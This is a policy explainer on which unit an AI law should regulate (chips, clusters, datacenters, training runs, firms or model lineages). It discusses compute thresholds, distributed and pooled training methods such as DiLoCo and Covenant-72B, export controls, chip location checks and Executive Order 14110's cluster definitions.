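# Choosing the regulated unit when AI training is spread across sites and actors

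## What a regulated unit is and what it has to do

A law on the development of artificial intelligence can place duties on anyone who buys a certain kind of chip, on the operator of a large datacenter, on companies above a certain size, or on whoever trains a model with more than a certain amount of computation. The thing a rule attaches to is its regulated unit. Governments have already begun to choose units. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most computation-heavy general-purpose models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, counts three US states with safety statutes for frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for a US federal law. Drafters have to pick a unit early because the choice largely settles whom the law covers and what an inspector could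 check.

### Chips, models and training compute

An AI model consists mostly of weights, often many billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. During training, a developer runs examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. The arithmetic runs on specialized chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one task. A datacenter is a site that houses one or more clusters, with their power and cooling.

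Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a very large body of text, images or other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, which developers then refine. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Different companies sometimes carry out different stages, since anyone who has the weights can continue training the model. By the end of 2025, more than 100,000 models had been derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) maintained by USCC, a US congressional commission on China.

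Most existing thresholds count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are easy to confuse with FLOP per second, a measure of chip speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled; FLOP per second would then be the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, one chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 operations, the level in the EU's AI Act, and ten thousand years to reach 10^26, the level in California's law.

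Developers reach that scale by using many chips at once. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At full rated speed, those chips would have performed more than 6 × 10^25 operations. The research institute Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a third of that. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so the number of chips and days gives only an upper limit on training compute.

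By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations. The largest training run for which it gives a figure, Grok 4's, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The largest known datacenter, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each about three times as powerful as an A100. If the whole site trained one model at a third of its rated speed, it would pass 10^26 operations in about two and a half days.

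### Trigger, duty-holder and checkpoint

A regulated unit can serve three functions in a law. It can be the trigger, the fact that makes the rule apply; the duty-holder, the person or organization that must comply and that a regulator can penalize; or the checkpoint, the place or party through which a regulator can verify what happened. Discussions of "regulating compute" or "regulating models" often conflate these functions, but a drafter can use a different unit for each.

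California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses several units. The trigger is a model whose training, including the developer's later modifications, took more than 10^26 operations. The duty-holder is the developer, which has heavier duties if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The main checkpoint is the model's release, when the developer must publish a report on the model. Because the developer counts the operations itself, the checkpoint is much weaker than the trigger.

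Duties vary in the same way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sorts the requirements that lawmakers have proposed into four groups: notifying the government before a frontier training run, informing it about physical and cyber security, reporting large datacenters and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. The duty to notify most naturally attaches to a training run, and the duty to share test results attaches most naturally to a model. A datacenter operator could report its own facility without knowing anything about the training runs or models involved.

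### Six candidates

Most proposals draw on six units.

| Unit | What it is | What a rule could count |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | A single processor for AI work | Its speed, or the number a buyer acquires |
| Cluster | Chips networked closely enough to work on one task | The operations per second they can perform together |
| Datacenter | The site that houses the clusters | Electric power or total chip capacity |
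| Training run | The computation that produces or updates one model's weights, wherever it takes place | Total operations |
| Firm | The company that develops models, with or without its affiliates | Revenue, or yearly spending on AI research |
| Model lineage | A model together with its ancestors and descendants | Operations summed over generations, or capabilities in tests |

Counting chips, clusters or datacenters tells a regulator how much computation someone could perform, whereas a training run is computation that someone does perform. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked, used both measures. It required reports on models trained with more than a set number of operations and, as Heim and Koessler point out, separate reports on clusters above a set capacity per second, whether or not the owner trained anything on them. The regulated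 unit can also be a firm, which outlasts its models, or a model lineage, which can pass through many firms.

### Five tests for a unit

Heim and Koessler assess training compute against a list of desirable features, among them that it tracks risk, resists circumvention and is open to outside verification. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group of academics wrote for the state's governor, adds the practical matter of when a developer can know that a rule applies. Five questions cover most of this ground and can be put to any of the six units:

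- Does the unit track risk?
- Can a regulator see it?
- Can the duty-holder comply?
- How easily is it divided?
- How soon does its definition go out of date?

Training compute is a fairly good indicator of risk. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors shrink predictably as training compute grows, a pattern described by scaling laws, and models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* observes. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, exposed this weakness when they were released in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that the small version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell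 below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Ordinary measures of a firm's size are even worse indicators of risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that a threshold based on head count could miss a small and influential developer such as DeepSeek while covering a huge company in another industry that is only trying AI out. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favor basing the trigger on the firm, suggest using yearly spending on AI research or compute instead, which largely avoids that problem.

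Equipment is easier for a regulator to observe than the other possible units. Epoch AI tracks datacenters from satellite images and building permits, without the owner's cooperation. But a regulator can learn little from an image about what runs inside a building, and needs records from the developer or the company that supplied the computing. Heim and Koessler argue that a supplier can confirm how much compute a customer used without disclosing proprietary details. Other quantities, such as the size of a training dataset, may be visible only to the developer. Relying on developers carries a practical risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether they were in scope and was followed by widespread non-compliance.

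A duty-holder can comply only if it learns of the duty in time and controls the thing the duty concerns. Developers estimate training compute before a run, if only to budget for it, but they get test results only once the model exists and user numbers only after release. A rule about how developers handle training data therefore cannot sensibly depend on user numbers, because training is over by the time the developer crosses the threshold. As for control, a datacenter owner can find out who its customers are and how many chips they rent, but it would struggle to test a customer's model for dangerous capabilities.

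The fourth question is about splitting, which means dividing an activity so that each part falls below a threshold the whole would cross. Toner and Fist, summarizing a series of expert workshops on frontier regulation in 2023, warned of this with an example from US finance, where a duty to report transactions above $10,000 led many people to break large payments into smaller ones. Heim and Koessler regard training compute as fairly robust to circumvention because a developer who uses less of it will generally get a less capable model. This reasoning works for a developer who trains with less compute, but not for one who uses the same amount and records it as several separate activities. How easily developers can do this depends on the counting rules. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that some earlier recommendations, such as leaving out repeated computations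 and abandoned branches of a project, would let developers exclude substantial parts of their work from the count. Firms also divide into subsidiaries, so a revenue threshold usually comes with a clause on affiliates.

One way a definition can become outdated is that its compute threshold falls too far behind the frontier. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend holds, frontier models in two years will use 25 times as much compute as a threshold set at today's frontier. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dates the first known model above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025, and its median projection is about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The 2030 projections range from 61 to 528, but even 61 models would change the character of a rule meant for a handful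 of developers. An agency can deal with this problem if it has the power to update the threshold.

A definition is harder to repair when the concept behind it shifts. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent. A year later Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that the later stages made up 10 to 20 percent of total training compute, and that this share was rising. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that even "the model" may become an outdated idea if developers learn to adjust weights continuously after release. Courts, by contrast, have dealt with the corporation as a legal form for centuries.

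None of the six units does well on all five questions, but a unit rarely needs to, because the three jobs have different requirements. A trigger should be knowable early and hard to split, and it can be a rough guide to risk if it only prompts a closer look. Heim and Koessler would use training compute this way, as a first filter, and then use tests of the model to decide which precautions its developer must take. A duty-holder needs control over the activity and enough money to make a penalty matter. For a checkpoint, visibility is more important than almost anything else.

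### When the units come apart

For some years, a poor choice of regulated unit did little harm. When Toner and Fist wrote in 2023, a small number of companies trained frontier models on centralized, tightly connected clusters in large datacenters. Caputo (2025) describes how this helped governments, which could follow the companies by tracking the resources they gathered, and could roughly predict what a run would produce from its inputs. If one firm trains one model in one building, a rule on the cluster, the building, the run or the firm reaches the same people doing the same thing.

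One of the first splits was between owning a datacenter and using it. Epoch AI's datacenter records list owners and users separately, and the names often differ. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site and Anthropic uses it; SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2 and shares it with Anthropic and Cursor. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute each developer uses separately from what it owns, because some developers rent most of their compute. Some training runs have also outgrown a single site, including those for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Models also pass from one developer to another between stages of training. According to the USCC glossary, the most downloaded model on the sharing platform Hugging Face in late 2025 was a small video-captioning model that ByteDance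 had fine-tuned from one of Alibaba's.

The choice of unit can determine whether a threshold applies. Suppose a developer rents two datacenters from different owners and performs 6 × 10^25 operations in each to train one model. A threshold of 10^26 operations per training run covers the model, which took 1.2 × 10^26. The same threshold applied to each datacenter covers neither site. Now suppose one company publishes a base model after 8 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company downloads it and trains it for another 4 × 10^25. The finished model has again taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but neither company reached the threshold. A regulator would add the two figures only under a rule that counts operations across a model's lineage, and the drafters of that rule would still have to decide which company owes the duty.

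## Find out how training is divided among sites and actors

A developer that trains one model in two datacenters has to keep both sites working on the same weights. For years developers avoided this problem by putting all the chips in one place. Large companies now lay enough fiber-optic cable to synchronize sites hundreds of kilometers apart. Researchers have also devised training methods that send far less data between machines, so strangers can train a model together over ordinary internet connections.

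### How copies of a model stay in step

The usual way to divide a run between sites is data parallelism, in which every site has its own copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a single training step, which goes roughly like this:

1. The developer takes a batch of training data and gives each site a share in proportion to its computing capacity.
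2. Each site runs its share through its copy of the model and calculates a gradient, which shows how to change every weight to reduce the errors on that share.
3. The sites exchange their gradients and combine them.
4. Every site applies the same combined gradient to its copy. The copies are identical again, and the next batch can begin.

The exchange makes this one training run instead of several. Without it, each copy would learn only from its own share of the data, and the developer would end up with several different, undertrained models.

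The exchange is also the bottleneck, because a gradient contains one number for every weight and the sites have to send it after every batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion weights, over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits per second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and training requires some 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last around 5,000 years. Inside a datacenter, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, chips update one another several times a second. Even there, a bottleneck anywhere leaves the other GPUs idle until the last one finishes, as Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Azure, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

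### Training with fewer exchanges

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), a method in which each site takes many training steps alone before exchanging results with the others.

Suppose M sites start from the same weights, θ. Site m trains by itself for H steps, which turn its copy into θₘ. It then sends out the difference between the old and new weights, Δₘ = θ − θₘ. The sites average these differences:

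Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

In the simplest version, they then update the shared weights to

θ′ = θ − αΔ

where α sets the size of the update. If α is 1, the result is the plain average of all the copies. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates into the next one, and this produces much better models than plain averaging. Every site then replaces its copy with θ′ and starts another H steps.

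When H is 500, the sites communicate once for every 500 times they would under ordinary data parallelism, so traffic falls by a factor of 500. Epoch AI reports that performance fell only slightly at that setting. Later methods also shrink the messages or spread them out. Developers can round each number to fewer bits, send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round, or send the model in fragments while training continues.

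DiLoCo is not mathematically equivalent to ordinary training, and it uses compute less efficiently as the number of sites grows. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as many operations as a centralized run to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI presents this as a naive extrapolation, since nobody has trained a model this way on anything like 10,000 sites. The direction of the effect still matters for a compute threshold, because a given number of operations will tend to produce a weaker model if many loosely connected sites perform them.

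The original DiLoCo also makes every site stop for each exchange, so one slow or broken site delays the rest. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) removed this constraint. In their system, groups of chips train independently and send fragments of their weights to a central synchronizer. The synchronizer can proceed with updates from a single group, though it waits briefly for others. Updates from groups that have processed more data count for more. A group that fails can rejoin later.

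*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a simulation of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed about once a year, so one failed roughly every half minute. With the chips split into eight groups, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a version of ordinary data parallelism that can continue on fewer chips after a failure. The paper also describes a real test in which Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions. The connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between datacenters can provide, and training went more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization.

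The quality results look better than the earlier penalty would suggest. The models averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, against 64.4 percent for conventionally trained ones. Benchmark averages are coarse, though, and could miss a modest loss of effective compute. The experiments were also small by frontier standards. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token (a word or part of a word). By that estimate, one of the paper's larger runs, with 5 billion weights and 1 trillion training tokens, took about 3 × 10^22 operations, roughly one three-hundredth of the EU threshold. Douillard and colleagues found that their method compared better with ordinary training as models grew. If that trend continues, the penalty may be mild at the frontier, but that is also an extrapolation.

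### One organization with many sites

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two arrangements that policy discussions often treat as one. In distributed training, one organization coordinates the work of physically distant sites, and their example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, members of a community contribute the computers and no central organization coordinates them. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that the startup Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on contributors' chips on different continents. Both arrangements draw on the same technical advances, but a regulator investigating a distributed run will find one developer in charge. Epoch AI calls both arrangements "decentralized", so a drafter using its figures has to check which one they describe.

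Large developers divide their training mainly because of electricity. Epoch AI cites projections that the largest training clusters will need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest US power plant can produce. Utilities hesitate to commit that much power to one customer in one place, and requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. To see whether a developer could draw 10 gigawatts from several smaller sites instead, Epoch AI identified 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and imagined a datacenter near each one, linked by 4,800 kilometers of fiber.

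Such a network could perform 5 × 10^28 operations in about 100 days, a hundred times the training compute of Grok 4. Epoch AI considered using it to train a model with 72 trillion weights on batches of 1.1 billion tokens. The run would need about 1.8 million steps, which leaves less than five seconds for each. To limit the delay to 5 percent of each step, the sites would have to finish each exchange in about a quarter of a second.

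Distance adds little delay, since light in a fiber covers 4,800 kilometers in 24 milliseconds. Moving the gradients in the remaining time is harder and would take connections of 6 petabits per second, thirty times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the datacenters. At worst, a 100-day run would take 105 days.

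This calculation assumes ordinary data parallelism, with an exchange after every batch. A company that can afford 10 gigawatts of datacenters does not need DiLoCo, because it can buy the bandwidth instead. A much smaller training run gives the idea some practical support. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights on about 3,000 GPUs, split between two datacenters 1,000 kilometers apart, and kept over 96 percent of the speed it had achieved at a single site. Epoch AI's imagined network has 3.7 million GPUs, so many problems could still arise in scaling up.

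Epoch AI nonetheless expects companies to prefer big single campuses where they can get the power. Links between sites add points of failure and complicate the engineering, and using multiple sites means getting permits from many authorities. A single campus is also safer because future training methods might need more communication than long-distance links can carry.

Companies were building both linked sites and large single campuses in 2026. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater datacenters in Wisconsin and Georgia, which GeekWire puts roughly 700 miles apart, with a dedicated fiber network meant to let them work on the same training job. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, the Georgia site reached 636 megawatts in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates that site's capacity at 369 megawatts and says it began operating in April 2026, five months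 after Microsoft announced the link. Their combined 1,005 megawatts is slightly less than the capacity of the largest single campus, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle and which Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts at 1,037 megawatts. So far, linking the sites has not given Microsoft more capacity than a company can build in one place, but Microsoft said that land and power had made it necessary to spread the work.

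Ownership and use of the Georgia site are split between companies, as at New Carlisle. The datacenter company QTS built the site, Microsoft rents it and owns the chips, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI is probably one of the users.

Smaller customers can now rent the same arrangement. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that joins two datacenters 83 kilometers apart and presents them to the customer as a single cluster. A rule that defines a cluster by its building would count them as two.

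### Many contributors with a few chips each

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest pooled pretraining runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of what the largest frontier models used. The compute used in pooled runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier training compute grew fivefold a year.

If both trends continued, pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI doubts they will do so this decade, mainly because of the supply of chips. It considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, since developers have not yet combined all the known ways of saving bandwidth. But five and a half years of twentyfold annual growth would make pooled runs some 14 million times larger, and contributors would have to find enough computers for runs of that size.

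Epoch AI compared this with the largest networks of pooled computers to date. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate it would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, similar to GPT-4's training run. The Bitcoin network represents about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that pooled runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger than they were in 2025, which is still far below 14 million times. The companies that own the most chips have little reason to contribute, because they can build datacenters that train more efficiently.

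*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger, more recent pooled run, in which the company Covenant AI trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That works out at roughly 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join or leave, whereas INTELLECT-1 had accepted only approved contributors. Because of this hardware requirement, the participants were more like small datacenter operators than people lending out a home computer. At least 70 took part over the whole run, with an average of about 17 contributing to each update and a maximum of 20.

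The contributors used a training method related to DiLoCo. Each trained alone for 20 minutes and then uploaded a heavily compressed summary of the changes to its copy of the model. An automated validator tested whether the contributions reduced the model's errors and selected the ones to include. Each exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent about 94.5 percent of the time training. For INTELLECT-1, the figure was about 82 percent, with a model one-seventh the size.

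The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had trained on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6 percent but did better on some tests of everyday reasoning. The result is respectable for a pooled run, but LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023.

Covenant-72B is a reason to be cautious about the twentyfold growth rate. It used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, whose technical report had appeared 15 months earlier. That is growth of a little over fivefold a year, about the same rate as at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but if this pace holds, pooled training will stay roughly as far behind the frontier as it is now.

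Pooled training could cross a fixed legal threshold long before it catches up with frontier training. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is only about 21 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Pooled runs would reach it in about a year if their compute grew twentyfold annually, or in about two years if it grew fivefold. Epoch AI concludes that if regulators enforce a rule only through large datacenters, the rule can reach only models too large for pooled projects to train.

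Decentralization is also a matter of degree. Kryś and colleagues point out that most networks still depend on a central server for synchronization or on an organization that assigns the work, and that as of 2025 no project had become fully decentralized. Covenant AI's contributors came and went freely, but the project had a single training plan, which the team extended when fewer people than expected took part. A regulator working out who is responsible for a pooled run can therefore start with the people who coordinate it.

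Some networks divide the model as well as the data. Pluralis Research, another startup, gives each participant only some of the model's layers, and the participants pass intermediate results to one another. Computers with little memory can then help train a model too large for any of them to hold. Pluralis has trained models with about 8 billion weights this way. A contributor to such a network may never have a working copy of the model it helped train, whereas every contributor to Covenant-72B had one.

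### Reinforcement learning divides differently

Reinforcement learning involves both generating attempts at a task, which the developer scores, and adjusting the model's weights. Generating attempts runs the model without changing it, so the computers that do this don't need to exchange gradients. They can download the current weights, produce attempts and send them back.

In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the computers that generate outputs do not need the latest weights. They often use a version two to five updates old, so they can keep working while a newer one is on its way. This makes slow connections much less of a problem than in pretraining.

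Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI describes as the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run up to the end of 2025. More than 800 participating computers generated attempts to improve QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion weights. The project discarded groups of attempts from which the model had nothing to learn, so it had to generate more. The generating computers used about four times as much compute as those that updated the weights, so roughly 80 percent of the computation took place on machines that never changed the model. A legal definition of training could easily leave out that share.

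INTELLECT-2 shows that training work can be distributed to outside contributors, but not that this produces a good model. Kryś and colleagues cite an evaluation in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they could not tell whether the decentralized method was the cause. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

Frontier developers can divide reinforcement learning in the same way among their own sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes how the company can allocate the stages of training and the generation of synthetic data across its linked datacenters. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a real 10-gigawatt run to go to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which are easier to spread out than pretraining. As these stages use a larger share of the compute, a developer will have less need to keep a whole project at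 one site.

### How common each form is at the frontier

Developers publish little about where they train, so a ranking has to rely on a few disclosures and on what companies are building. At the end of 2026 the order, from most to least common, is probably this:

1. One developer divides a run among the clusters and buildings of a single campus. Every frontier model needs many thousands of chips, and the biggest campuses are still growing. Epoch AI projects that five of them will exceed 1,500 megawatts by 2028, though a campus may host many separate jobs.
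2. One developer divides pretraining among several sites over fast dedicated connections. Google did this with the first Gemini models. According to the reference page *multicluster training*, groups of 4,096 chips each held a copy of the model, and Google synchronized the groups within and across datacenters. The distances can be modest: a Google region in Iowa and Nebraska that Kryś and colleagues use as an illustration spans about 100 kilometers.
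3. One developer sends reinforcement learning or data generation to other sites. This may already be more common than dividing pretraining, since it is technically easier, but companies have disclosed less about it.
4. One developer pretrains across distant sites with a low-communication method such as Decoupled DiLoCo. The published examples are research runs with models far below frontier size.
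5. Many independent parties pool their chips. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the training compute of Grok 4.

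## Decide what to attach to chips, clusters and datacenters

All five arrangements depend on physical chips, and someone has to house, power and cool them. A regulator can therefore learn a good deal from hardware before any developer reports a training run. The chip, the cluster and the datacenter suit different duties, but none of them suits a duty to test a model. A seller can find out who is buying its chips, the owner of a cluster can report how fast it is, and a datacenter operator can check who its customers are.

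### Chips

US export controls already attach to individual chips. Anyone who wants to send a controlled chip to certain countries or buyers needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a part of the US Commerce Department. The bureau first controlled advanced AI chips in October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the definition a year later. The revised definition relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's top speed with the precision of its arithmetic:

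TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992. An H100 performs about 989 trillion, which gives it about 15,800. TPP weights each operation by its bit length, so the score stays stable when a chip has a faster, less precise mode. An H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second, but each counts half as much.

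The 2023 definition covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers a datacenter chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 if its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. The density test is meant to stop manufacturers from selling several small chips, each below 4,800, that together do the work of one large chip.

The 2022 version had a different weakness, because it applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as an A100 but had slower links, so it fell outside the definition. The bureau dropped the link-speed condition in 2023. Low-communication training has since made slow links between sites less of a handicap. Link speed inside a server still matters, and Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could put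 more weight on it and on the speed of a chip's memory.

US export rules already take memory bandwidth into account. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved license applications for some chips going to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided the applicant meets certain conditions. To qualify, a chip needs a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but the newer B200 does not because its TPP is about 36,000.

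A chip's specifications determine whether the controls cover it. If they do, the need for a license depends on the chip's destination and where the buyer is headquartered. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there would divert chips. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

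An export license records where a chip is supposed to go, but the buyer may later move or sell it. A chip registry would keep a current record of each chip's serial number, owner and address, and owners would have to report every transfer. The regulator could then count the chips one owner keeps at different sites, which is hard to do from records of individual sales. But a registry is only as accurate as the owners' reports, so the regulator would also need some way to check where the chips are.

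The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would introduce such checks for exported chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the checks could be inspections, statements from the company that has the chips, or signals from the chips themselves.

Timing a signal's round trip can establish roughly where a chip is. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light in a fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. A server in Singapore that received such a reply could rule out Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometers away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. The method depends on the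 key staying inside the chip.

The industry has disputed, at least in public, that this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its mandates "potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia staff had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that they could do it. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt software that can track processors for US government audits, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The announcement weakens the feasibility objection, although software that works with a cooperative customer might not work against a smuggler.

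The Chip Security Act leaves the choice of method open. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips abroad. Periodic audits at the buyer's approved site would meet that requirement. Rehman objects that periodic inspections need not be random, and that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move things before they arrive.

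As of early December 2026, the bill was close to passing but was not yet law. An effort to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defense bill was under way by July, when China objected, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. One of the other measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales of chips in the B200's class to China for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, concerns the machines that make chips.

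On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last the sponsors needed. The head of an advocacy group was more cautious, putting the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

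The main advantage of attaching AI development rules to chips is that the rules still apply when a training run is split up. A license requirement or location check applies in the same way to a chip on Microsoft's Georgia campus and to one that a volunteer contributes to a pooled run.

The disadvantage is that a regulator can know who owns a chip and where it is without knowing what it is computing. The same chip can train a model one week and answer users' questions the next. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that serving a popular model can eventually take several orders of magnitude more computation than training it, so a large stock of chips is weak evidence of a large training run. Chip rules can support duties about sale, ownership and location, but a regulator cannot use them to identify which model to ask about. The Chip Security Act also covers only chips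 that leave the United States, so it would not apply to a site such as New Carlisle.

### Clusters

A rule on clusters comes a little closer to training, because it counts chips that can work on one task. The natural duty is to report capacity. Executive Order 14110 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report its existence, its location and its total computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the order covered clusters that met three conditions:

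- The machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter."
- They were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s," which means that each machine could reach every other, if necessary through machines in between.
- Together they had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The third condition amounts to about 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic, but the order did not specify the precision, and 50,000 H100s would reach the same figure with 8-bit arithmetic. A cluster at the threshold, running at a third of its rated speed, would take about 35 days to perform 10^26 operations, the order's general threshold for reporting a model. The two thresholds therefore covered developers of roughly the same size.

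The first condition assumes a single site. Suppose a company has 60,000 H100s in each of two datacenters and connects them with a dedicated fiber line, as Microsoft has done with its Fairwater sites. The combined capacity is 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, but the order would have covered neither datacenter's cluster.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a lasting version in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. Companies would have reported every quarter on large clusters and training runs, including any planned for the next six months. The proposal kept the 10^20 threshold but excluded sparsity, a way of skipping zeros that can double a chip's advertised speed. It raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the single-datacenter wording,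 so two connected sites could in principle count as one cluster.

Two parts of the proposal still reflected the assumption of a single site. The first was the phrase "data center networking," which ordinarily means the equipment inside a datacenter, so a company could have argued that a fiber line between Wisconsin and Georgia did not qualify. The second was the speed threshold of 300 gigabits per second. The connections in Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo were far slower, so the proposal would have treated the test's four regions as separate clusters however closely they worked together. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had made the rule final.

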